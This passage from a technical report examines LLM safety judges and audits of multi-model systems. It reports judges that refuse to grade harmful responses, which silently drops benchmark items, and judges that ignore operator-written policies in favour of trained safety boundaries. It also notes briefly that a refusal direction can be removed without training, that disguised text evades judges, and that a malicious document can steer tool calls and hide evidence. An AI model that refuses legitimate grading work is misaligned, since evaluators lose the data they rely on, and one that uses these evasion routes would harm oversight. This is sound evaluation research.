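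When the models had to reply with a single letter, they almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had refused in most of its open-ended runs. They also answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones they had never refused.

The open and multiple-choice prompts differed in several ways, so the researchers took 154 questions that Llama had mostly refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form, and varied only the instructions while keeping the question and options fixed. They measured refusal by the probability that the reply would begin with "I", which opened 99.5% of Llama's refusals and 1.7% of its other answers. This probability was about 0.5 with no instruction and between 0.34 and 0.52 when the model was told only to answer a multiple-choice question. It fell to about 0.05 when the model was told to reply with only a letter, so that instruction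 caused most of the drop.

The refusal signal inside Llama also weakened. At layer 11, the hidden states for the mostly refused questions had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12 in open form but only about 0.04 in multiple-choice form, compared with about 0.03 for harmless prompts. In Qwen, the difference had the same sign but was too small and noisy to be strong evidence.

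The researchers then switched off the ten attention units in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal token rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random units in the same layers had almost no effect. Choosing a letter seems to compete with refusing, though switching off these units restored only a small part of the refusal.

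A judge limited to a one-word verdict should therefore refuse less often than one that writes freely. The format may also reduce a distortion that Zhao and colleagues' experiment suggested, in which a tendency to refuse pushes the verdict towards "not harmful". But the models in this study were answering dangerous questions, whereas a judge grades answers. The dangerous text is already in the judge's prompt, and a verdict of "harmful" adds no dangerous information, so a judge may seldom refuse and the format would have less to suppress. Harmful reference prompts also had a much higher cosine with the refusal direction, 0.34, so the refusal signal for more blatant material could be harder to remove.

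### Missing verdicts

Some judges fail to return verdicts on harmful material. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a case from the evaluation of a small Brazilian Portuguese chat model. The judge refused to score responses to two of the benchmark's six safety questions, whatever the response contained. The provider's interface delivers these refusals as normal replies, not errors, so the evaluation silently dropped both questions. A model could have given a dangerous answer to either one without affecting its safety score. The researchers had to correct eight earlier reports.

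A safety layer in the provider's interface triggered these refusals, so they are weak evidence that refusal training in the judge's own weights carries over to grading. The gap in the data is the same whichever of the two caused the refusals.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, although they asked the judges only for "YES-UNSAFE" or "NO-SAFE". Because of content filtering, Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned no usable verdict for more than 10% of the items from Sorry-Bench, a set of unsafe requests and responses. *AfriGuard* (2026), which tests safety in African languages, also reports that the safety-first design of many models can make them less suitable as judges, particularly in languages with little training data. But in an audit by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini returned a verdict on all 200 responses, some of which were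 violent or hateful.

Missing verdicts can also change a panel's decision. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, combined seven judges by majority vote and left out any that failed to answer. Suppose three judges vote "harmful" and four vote "safe", so the response passes. If two of those four had returned no verdict, the same response would have been labelled harmful by three votes to two.

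### Recognising refusals and recognising harm

Judges are fairly good at telling whether another model has refused. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), an expert labelled 1,540 replies, and two judges agreed with the expert with a Cohen's kappa above 0.89. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

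where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from how often each side uses each label. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Martorell and colleagues show how much worse a judge can be at recognising harm than refusal. Three human annotators labelled each of 60 responses. On refusal, the judge, a DeepSeek model, agreed with the majority label for 88% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.77. On harmfulness, the majority marked six responses as harmful and the judge marked none. They still agreed on 54 of 60 (90%), but a judge that always answers "not harmful" would be expected to agree with these annotators 90% of the time by chance, so $p_o = p_e$ and kappa is 0.

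Six harmful responses are too few to measure the judge's sensitivity precisely. A judge that catches 39% of harmful responses would still miss all six about one time in twenty. The instructions were also strict, since a response counted as harmful only if it contained a usable detail that advanced harm. The annotators agreed only moderately ($\kappa = 0.42$), and the other five judges the researchers tried had kappas for harmfulness between −0.03 and 0.47. The researchers therefore reported only refusals.

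A judge can also recognise a refusal and give it an unreasonable score. Menezes and colleagues cite a study by Pasch in which judges rated refusals on ethical grounds more favourably than people did. This bias would be expected if refusal training carried over to grading. By contrast, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that judges tended to favour compliance when human annotators disagreed about whether a model should have complied or refused. Judges also preferred refusals that suggested a solution or encouraged the user to seek help over refusals that only said the model could not comply.

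Both results could be right. Judges might be lenient towards refusals that most people dislike and still prefer compliance in contested cases. But a developer can't assume that every judge favours refusals and subtract a fixed amount from refusals' scores. Attributing either tendency to refusal training would require a matched comparison.

### Judges given a different safety policy

What counts as unsafe depends on the service. A news organisation may need a chatbot to describe violence that a children's service would prohibit. Developers usually handle this by writing their policy into the judge's prompt, and Alloula and colleagues tested whether that works. Their 13 judges were ten general chat models and three models that their developers had fine-tuned for safety classification.

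They measured two properties. Let $f(x \mid s)$ be a judge's verdict on a text $x$ under policy $s$. Sensitivity is the share of $N$ texts on which the verdict changes when the prompt also contains an explanation $c_i$, such as the meaning of a slang word:

$$\text{Sens} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i, c_i \mid s) \ne f(x_i \mid s)\}.$$

Steerability is the share on which the verdict changes when a new policy $s'$ replaces the old one:

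$$\text{Steer} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i \mid s') \ne f(x_i \mid s)\}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the verdicts differ and 0 otherwise. Neither formula accounts for whether a change was correct, so the researchers also measured accuracy against human labels.

The main test used 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Variant A of the policy classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Variant B classified any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, including a question about where to find resources on self-harm. The judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts under these policies, but on average they changed 5%.

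Removing the policy from the prompt hardly affected accuracy under the original policy. The judges could apparently reach much the same verdicts from their training alone. A high score on an ordinary evaluation therefore doesn't show that a judge follows the written policy if that policy resembles what the judge already learned.

The judges could follow unfamiliar policies when those did not conflict with their training. Under one policy, any mention of a ball sport was unsafe and everything else was safe. On neutral texts about sport and other subjects, most judges were more than 95% accurate, though two of the safety-specific judges, Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron Safety Guard, did significantly worse. The judges then applied the same policy to the 779 multilingual requests. None mentioned sport, so the correct verdict was always "safe", even for requests that would normally count as dangerous.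 Most judges managed this, but Nemotron, the two Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, each got more than 15% wrong.

When the researchers kept the definitions but replaced the labels "unsafe" and "safe" with "category 1" and "category 2", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new policies. This suggests that the judges had understood the definitions, and that the idea of safety itself made them revert to their usual boundary between safe and unsafe. The table gives average accuracy on the multilingual data, with both types of error weighted equally.

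| Policy | Requests, safety labels | Requests, neutral labels | Responses, safety labels | Responses, neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.2% | 68.1% | 72.6% | 70.8% |
| Variant A | 57.5% | 68.1% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Variant B | 54.1% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 49.4% |

Neutral labels helped a great deal with requests under variant A but reduced accuracy on responses under variant B by 19 points. Across all the datasets, they improved accuracy in eight of ten comparisons under the changed policies. A judge that changes more verdicts therefore isn't always more accurate, and developers would have to test neutral labels on their own policy.

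These results are the clearest case in which something from safety training seems to survive in a component and make it worse at its job. They do not prove that safety training is the cause, because the study includes no judge without it, and the judges could have picked up opinions about what is dangerous from ordinary text. Rigidity also has an advantage, since rigid judges may be harder to talk out of a sensible policy. Alloula and colleagues warn that more adaptable judges are also more vulnerable to wrong or irrelevant information. They also cite a smaller study by Weng and colleagues, in which some judges adapted to a change from a strict policy to a lenient one.

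Sensitivity was a separate property. Explanations raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%, on 194 English requests that involved slang or events from after July 2024. On the multilingual requests, explanations of local terms gave no consistent benefit, probably because most judges already knew the terms. Irrelevant explanations did little damage. Nemotron was the most sensitive judge in all four experiments although it had difficulty with the sports policy, so a judge that uses new facts may still not follow a new rule.

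### Errors that judges share

Developers often add a second judge to catch the first judge's mistakes, but this helps less when both make the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues examined this for judges that supply rewards in training. Their main judge was Jev, a commercial model that returns only the probability that a response is harmful. The system accepts Jev's verdict when Jev's confidence is at least 93% and can send the rest to a stronger judge. A harmful response that Jev confidently passes therefore never reaches the stronger judge.

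Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, or 11.2%, and never confidently flagged a harmless one. The researchers then tested two open safety classifiers, letting each send the same share of responses to a stronger judge. Llama Guard 3 confidently passed 29 of the harmful responses, including 15 that Jev had also passed. WildGuard confidently passed 33, including 16 that Jev had also passed. If the errors of Jev and Llama Guard 3 were independent, they would share about three misses, and a system that used both would miss 1.2% of the harmful responses. Because they share 15, it misses 5.6%.

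Stronger judges also missed harmful responses that Jev had passed. Lee and colleagues trained chat models with Jev's scores as the reward and had people label 200 responses from late in training. The 200 included ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o-mini caught none of the ten, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught at most one each.

Disagreement about what counts as harmful may explain part of this blind spot. The two annotators who labelled the 200 responses had a kappa of only 0.21, and they did not agree that any of the ten was harmful. Borderline responses would produce shared errors even in judges with nothing in common. The overlap could also come from similar training data, and the experiment can't separate these causes. In either case, agreement between judges is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

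The effect on training depended on the form of the reward. When the reward was Jev's probability, the rate of harmful responses that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 runs. In one Llama run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. Other harmful responses declined faster, so the ones Jev missed made up a larger share of those that remained. When the reward was 1 for "safe" and 0 for "harmful", this rate rose from 2.4% to 3.9% in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other.

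Those last two models still resisted attacks better than the original on HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, so the benchmark score alone would not have shown the increase. But the rates come from another classifier, Qwen3Guard, which seems to overestimate this kind of harm. Of 60 responses that it flagged and Jev confidently passed, people confirmed only 13.3% as harmful.

### Purpose-trained classifiers and human labels

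One way to avoid refusals is to use a model trained to classify instead of chat. Llama Guard, WildGuard and Nemotron Safety Guard are language models fine-tuned on examples labelled safe or unsafe, which should make them less likely to produce an apology instead of a verdict. But the sports experiment shows that this training can also fix a particular policy more firmly in the model. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-Safeguard, the third safety-specific judge in that experiment, to label content according to a policy, and it was not among the judges that Alloula and colleagues singled out for poor results.

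Encoder-based judges process the whole conversation in both directions and output a label. They don't generate text, so they cannot refuse. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two such models, Ettin-150M and Ettin-400M, on the majority votes of their seven judges. They then compared the encoders with the seven judges on 42,899 responses to requests from two benchmarks not used to train the encoders.

| Judge | Type | F1 | Precision | Harmful cases missed |
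|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate judge | Prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.767 | 0.743 | 20.8% |
| SorryBench judge | Prompted GPT-4o-mini | 0.706 | 0.585 | 11.2% |
| Ettin-150M | Encoder | 0.547 | 0.519 | 42.2% |
| Ettin-400M | Encoder | 0.449 | 0.304 | 14.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Safety classifier | 0.385 | 0.440 | 65.8% |
| Claude judge | Prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.319 | 0.190 | 0.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Safety classifier | 0.309 | 0.236 | 55.3% |

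The encoders did better than both versions of Llama Guard but worse than the two best prompted judges. They are also fast. On the same hardware, Ettin-150M processed up to 245 conversations a second, compared with 1.3 for Llama Guard 4. This makes them well suited to checking every conversation once and passing doubtful cases to a slower judge.

These results have two limitations. The encoders learned from the votes of other judges, so they may have inherited errors that those judges share. The benchmark labels also describe the request, not the response. If a model refuses a dangerous request, a judge that correctly rates the refusal as safe could lose points for missing harm. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how well each judge detects dangerous requests.

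In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as judges. Their benchmark contains 37,660 Chinese questions and responses, with each response labelled safe, unsafe or disputed. Several models assigned the labels, and three experts checked samples without seeing the models' labels. No judge both detected the highest share of unsafe responses and raised the fewest false alarms on disguised requests. Two ways of disguising text lowered detection in all seven. Al Masoud and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of judge security and also found significant vulnerabilities to deliberate manipulation.

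The judge's prompt can also change the result. Menezes and colleagues cite a study by Zhang in which different prompts for the same judge shifted the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points. Alloula and colleagues reworded the prompt but kept its definitions and answer format, and found that most of their judges were stable. Rewording a prompt slightly may therefore matter less than changing what it asks for.

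Human labels can reveal all of these problems, but only if the sample contains enough harmful responses. If 3% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 200 tests a judge's ability to detect harm on only about six cases, as happened in Martorell and colleagues' check. Oversampling responses that another judge has flagged gives more cases but still misses harm that every judge overlooks. Lee and colleagues therefore also included 98 responses that both of their classifiers had called safe. After weighting these to match the full set of responses, they estimated that only 0.1% of the responses both classifiers called safe were harmful.

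## Auditing a system built from several models

A developer who builds a product around a chat model can often find a safety score for the model, such as the share of harmful requests it refuses. That score describes the model's written replies. If the product uses some other output or internal signal from the model, the developer needs separate evidence of safety.

### Why a chat score does not carry over

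Let $\text{harm}(\cdot)$ be 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, and let $E_x$ denote the average over a set of requests $x$. A chat benchmark estimates

$$E_x\big[\text{harm}\big(\text{text sampled from softmax}(W h_{\text{last}})\big)\big].$$

For an image generator $G$ that reads layer $l$ of the same model, the rate that matters is

$$E_x\big[\text{harm}\big(G(h_1^{(l)}, \ldots, h_n^{(l)})\big)\big].$$

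The second expression contains neither $W$ nor any layer above $l$. Safety training that changed only those parts could therefore raise a poor chat score to an excellent one without changing any pictures. Two models that refuse equally often can also have different states at layer $l$, and so lead to different pictures. A good chat score is a reason to test whether the image generator benefits, but it is not an estimate of how often the generator produces unsafe pictures.

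*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) takes a stronger position, arguing that safety exists only for a whole system, including its social and organisational context, and that claims about safe components without a context of use are "merely technical artifice". This seems too strong for some safeguards. If a model never learned a dangerous fact, no readout can supply that fact unless the input contains it, and tests of the model alone can provide evidence of this. Refusal training has no comparable guarantee because it targets one readout.

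### Safe components in an unsafe combination

Even when every component passes a suitable test, the combination can fail. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves this for systems in which some capabilities require several others at once. Suppose one AI agent can read anonymised medical records ($a$) and another can search a public register ($b$). Neither can identify a patient alone, but together they can, by matching a birth date and town from the records against the register. If $c$ is the forbidden capability of identifying a patient, the rule is $a \wedge b \rightarrow c$. Each agent passes a test for $c$ when tested separately because it has only one of the two capabilities required.

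The smallest example needs three capabilities and one such rule. A diagram with arrows between pairs of capabilities cannot represent the rule, because each arrow starts from a single capability. The paper concludes that testing components separately gives no formal guarantee about the whole system, however well developers design the components. The proof shows only that such failures are possible, so experiments are needed to measure how often they occur. One case researchers have measured is a retriever that gives harmful passages to a safety-trained chat model.

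Safeguards can fail in combination too. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, conclude from a review of the security literature that "current defenses rarely compose". They describe an attack in which a malicious document influences what a system retrieves, biases the summary, triggers a tool call and hides the evidence in the final report. A filter on retrieved documents, a safety classifier and a restriction on tool calls might each work well alone and still miss the sequence. The example shows how a combination can fail, but not how often, and it assumes a deliberate attacker.

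### Testing the finished system

One way to audit such a system is to test the product's outputs without examining its components. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) argue for this in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*. What counts as safe depends on the product, the industry and the country, and safety training of the underlying model does not guarantee safety in deployment. Many companies also lack access to the model's weights or the expertise to study them, but they can still record the system's inputs and outputs and check them against explicit rules.

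Some of these rules concern the order of events. The rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice becomes

$$\Box(\text{invoice} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{paid}),$$

where $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond$ means "eventually". Alamdari and colleagues have a language model label the events in a log, and a separate program checks the labels against the formula. With this division of labour, even small labelling models matched or exceeded leading language models that judged the logs by themselves. For an image generator the rule can be simpler, namely that no picture is unsafe, and most of the difficulty lies in labelling the pictures.

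A test of the finished system measures the harm that users would encounter, including the effects of any filters, but it doesn't show which component caused a failure. An unsafe picture could result from the encoder, the generator's training data or a faulty filter, and each would need a different repair. A good result is equally hard to attribute to one component. If a filter is responsible for nearly all of a product's safety, a developer who credits the encoder might remove the filter.

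In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) describe a workplace chatbot for mental health support. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database supplies recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside classifier labels the situation a crisis, and a language model writes a suitable response to a crisis. The company then receives a formal report about a moment of stress. Testing the whole chatbot would reveal the overreaction but not which component caused it, and testing the language model alone might miss the problem because the model responded sensibly to its input.

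Neumann and Singh argue for audits that follow effects from one component to the next. They call the accumulated interactions between components a cascade. Such audits are difficult because different companies control the components, each company usually sees only its own, and some components run only for certain inputs. The paper presents no experiment, and its proposals, such as tracking how each component transforms the data, are directions for research.

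In the chatbot example, an auditor with enough access could rerun the conversation, changing only the classifier's verdict from "crisis" to "no crisis". If the formal report disappears, the verdict was necessary for it. If the report remains, the verdict may still have contributed, because the messages about late nights might be enough on their own to produce the report. The auditor would then have to change both the verdict and the messages. A matched comparison of two encoders follows the same logic.

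### An audit procedure

The procedure below combines these arguments with the controls that researchers have used on encoders and reward models. It is not an established standard. The running example is an audit of whether refusal training in Qwen3-4B makes Z-Image's pictures safer.

1. Record exactly what the system takes from the model: the checkpoint (the particular saved version of the weights), the layer, the tokens, the template and any later training. Z-Image reads the next-to-last layer of Qwen3-4B, while FLUX.2 Klein reads other layers of the same model, so a result for one may not hold for the other. Natanzi and Tang also recommend reporting random seeds and the rules for classifying refusals.
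2. Before running any test, state which pathway the safeguard is thought to depend on and what result would refute this. Here the claim might be that refusal training changes the next-to-last layer's states for harmful prompts, and that the generator responds with safer pictures. The auditor could decide in advance to reject any claim of a useful benefit if the whole 95% interval for it lies below 2 percentage points.
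3. Run a matched comparison. The auditor generates pictures with the chat model as the encoder and again with a copy that no longer refuses, using the same prompts, seeds and settings. A separate chat test should confirm that the copy has stopped refusing.
4. Add a third encoder with a random change of the same size, and test all three on harmless prompts. If the random change alters the unsafe rate about as much as removing refusal does, the difference probably has little to do with refusal. The harmless prompts show whether a drop in unsafe pictures comes from a damaged generator.
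5. Measure harm in the final pictures with at least two classifiers, and have people label a sample from every version. If the product has filters, run the test with and without them. The run with filters measures what users would encounter, and the run without them makes the encoder's contribution easier to see.
6. Repeat the audit after anyone fine-tunes or replaces a component, including a filter or a judge.

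The random change in step 4 also helps estimate how much of an increase in unsafe outputs is specific to refusal. Suppose the unsafe rate is 20% with the chat model, 26% with refusal removed and 24% with the random change. Removing refusal adds 6 points, but a random change of the same size adds 4, so only about 2 points are specific to refusal. Averaging over several random directions is better than using one, which may be unusual.

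People need to label pictures from every version because a classifier may make different errors on each. If a fraction $p$ of pictures is truly unsafe, and a classifier catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, it reports a rate of

$$s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Suppose 15% of pictures are unsafe with either encoder, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of safe pictures ($f$ = 5%). If it catches 80% of the unsafe pictures made with one encoder but only 60% of those made with the other, perhaps because the second set looks less realistic, it flags 16.3% of all pictures in the first case and 13.3% in the second. The 3-point difference comes entirely from the classifier. A second classifier may not reveal the problem, since classifiers often make the same errors.

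Step 6 is demanding when several components change. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) studies an AI agent's harness, the software around its language model. It defines a compositional failure as unsafe behaviour that appears only when several updates are active together, although each is safe and useful by itself. For a failure involving three or more updates, every smaller combination must also be safe. Five updates have 31 combinations and ten have 1,023, so developers soon can't test them all. The paper proposes monitoring risky interactions while the system runs. Natanzi and Tang recommend running a fixed set of safety and usefulness tests after every fine-tuning run, which is easier but can miss rare combinations.

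### How many prompts and how many training runs

The encoder experiments by Friedrich and colleagues provide numbers for a worked example. With filtered training data, 16.6% of pictures were unsafe with the T5-Gemma encoder and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, each on 10,000 prompts. For two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on $n$ prompts, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

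The difference is 7.0 points, with an interval of about 6.1 to 7.9. With 500 prompts per generator, the interval would be about 2.8 to 11.2. An auditor could still conclude that the SafeCLIP generator produced fewer unsafe pictures, but the reduction might be anywhere from a sixth to two-thirds.

Detecting smaller effects takes many more prompts. An auditor would need about 3,200 prompts for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 10% to 8%. Using the same prompts for both systems usually makes the estimate more precise, if the analysis accounts for the pairing. Suppose 10% of prompts produce an unsafe picture only with the first encoder and 3% only with the second. The difference is again 7 points, but with 500 prompts the interval narrows to between 3.9 and 10.1.

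All of these intervals treat the two generators as fixed. They leave out the variation that arises when developers train a generator again with another random seed. Friedrich and colleagues' repeats of the T5-Gemma condition, which varied the seeds for both training and image generation, ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%. Suppose, for illustration, that training runs vary with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. With one run per encoder and 10,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference is then

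$$\sqrt{2.5^2 + 2.5^2 + 0.47^2} \approx 3.6 \text{ points},$$

where 0.47 is the contribution from the prompts. The interval becomes roughly 0 to 14, and adding prompts would hardly narrow it. Five runs per encoder would reduce it to between about 3.8 and 10.2.

The appropriate interval depends on the question. A company that wants to know whether one finished generator is safer than another can ignore the variation between training runs, because it will release those particular generators. A researcher who wants to know whether an encoder makes generators safer in general has to include that variation.

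### When encoders cannot simply be swapped

A trained generator accepts only vectors of the size it was built for. A chat model and a copy of it with refusal removed produce vectors of the same size, and the base model usually does too, so an auditor can swap one for another directly. Replacing T5-Gemma with CLIP normally requires a new generator.

Training a small adapter to convert the new encoder's vectors into the expected format takes less compute. But the adapter may discard the part of the vectors that the safeguard changed, so the auditor should train adapters in the same way for the encoder with the safeguard and for its matched counterpart without it. Even then, finding no difference between the two encoders could mean either that the safeguard has no effect or that neither adapter passes on the relevant information.

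If the auditor trains new generators, the auditor should use the same pictures, captions, number of steps and set of seeds for every encoder, and check that the generators reach similar quality on harmless prompts. Several runs per encoder are feasible for a small generator such as PRX, but may not be for a large commercial one, whose training data may also be unavailable outside the company.

Training new generators shows what an encoder does under a particular training recipe, but a customer may instead want to know about the released generator, which came from a single training run and may have been fine-tuned later. An audit of a product should test that generator directly. Where retraining is impossible, the auditor can still compare encoders of matching size, but should limit the conclusion to the finished generator.

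### What EU law requires model providers to pass on

An auditor outside the company that made the language model depends on that company for much of the information in step 1. The EU AI Act requires some disclosure for general-purpose AI models. Under Article 53, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider of such a model must give documentation to "providers of AI systems" who intend to integrate it. The documentation must explain the model's abilities and limitations well enough for those providers to meet their own duties under the Act.

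Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents. They include the model's intended tasks, the types of system it can be part of, its architecture and number of parameters, its input and output formats, and information about the data used for training, testing and validation. The list doesn't include safety-test results, safeguards or hidden states. Providers must also document their evaluation results, but that documentation is for the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, and for national authorities, which can request it. A downstream developer could argue that a safeguard's failure in a text encoder is a "limitation" that the provider must explain. Article 53 seems to permit that reading, but Annex XII doesn't explicitly require such an explanation.

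A model provider's duties continue after someone builds the model into a system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how responsibility is divided. The company that first supplies a model on the EU market is the model's provider, and the company that puts the finished system on the market may be the system's provider. If the original developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, a company that integrates the model into a system for the EU market becomes the model's provider as well.

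Many developers who reuse a chat model have no right to this documentation. Article 53 exempts models released under a free and open-source licence if the weights, architecture and usage information are public. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Under the guidelines, models also lose the exemption if their licences forbid commercial use or require another licence above a certain number of users. Public weights let an auditor study the states directly, but they don't show which tests the developer ran.

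Article 53 refers to providers of AI systems, but a developer who turns a chat model into an embedding model for others to use has made another model, so it is unclear whether that developer is entitled to the documentation. CERRE (2025), a regulation think tank, observes that the Act is written for a largely linear chain from model to system to deployer, although many products combine several models.

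What a component outputs also affects whether it counts as a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's indicative criterion, a general-purpose model is trained with more than $10^{23}$ operations and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A judge that writes text can meet this criterion. An embedding model that outputs only vectors, or a reward model that outputs only scores, would normally not. The criterion allows exceptions, however, and the guidelines include neither type in their examples of models outside the category, such as transcription and image-upscaling models. A large image generator can qualify on its own. The guidelines give the example of a 1-billion-parameter diffusion model trained for 200,000 GPU hours, which amounts to about $10^{23}$ operations.

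### When a modifier becomes a provider

A developer who fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model could also take on a provider's duties, but according to the guidelines, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional and limits the new provider's documentation to the modification, including any new training data.

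Converting a chat model into an embedding model takes far less compute than this threshold. The guidelines estimate training compute as $6PD$, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For a model with 4 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, this gives about $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so the threshold, a third of that, is $2.9 \times 10^{23}$. A conversion that takes four hours on one graphics processor, with a peak of 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, uses about $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations. It would need more than 100,000 times as much compute to reach the threshold.

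The compute used to modify a model is a poor indicator of whether a safeguard survived. A reward model's preference for sound advice reversed after fine-tuning on just 1,000 pairs, and removing a refusal direction requires no training. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, instead uses changes in behaviour to decide whether a modified model counts as new. That approach would fit safeguards better, but only if the tests covered the readout that the next developer uses, because a modified model might behave as before in chat and differently as a retriever.

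A separate rule covers modified systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a third party whose change results in a high-risk AI system may become its provider. Because this depends on the system's risk category under the Act, even a change that requires little compute could have legal consequences.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

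### Documentation for uses other than chat

Companies that build safety-critical products often need to justify the safety of a whole application, including parts from other suppliers. A supplier can help by providing a component safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its part is safe under stated conditions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) finds that customers would benefit from such cases for frontier AI models, but that developers do not currently make them available.

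In a role-playing exercise, Barrett and colleagues considered a fictional robotics company that wanted to write product code with Gemini 2.5. They examined whether Google DeepMind's published argument that the model was incapable of scheming, the nearest available substitute for a component safety case, could serve as one. They had significant concerns about its relevance and found objections they could not resolve. They then restricted the model to use as a coding agent for product development and designed further controls around it. They also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more controls and evidence. The existing safety argument did not transfer, even though writing code is closer to chat than a text encoder's task is.

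Natanzi and Tang suggest extending model cards, the summaries developers publish with their models, into "security cards" that also disclose how developers aligned the model, its known limitations and the intended limits of its use. If others may reuse the model as a component, the card could also list the readouts on which the developer tested each safeguard and the common ones it did not test. Even the exact checkpoint can be hard to identify from published descriptions, as with the T5-Gemma encoder in *No Safe Dose*.

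Developers can't test every system that someone might build from their model, but they can make such tests easier by releasing matched checkpoints, as *Deep Ignorance* did. For refusal training, the most useful pair would be two chat models whose training differs only in the refusal examples. Releasing the model trained without those examples carries some risk of misuse, although the added risk may be small for an open-weight model, since others can already remove much of its refusal behaviour. A developer unwilling to publish that version could run the comparison privately and report the results for a few common readouts.
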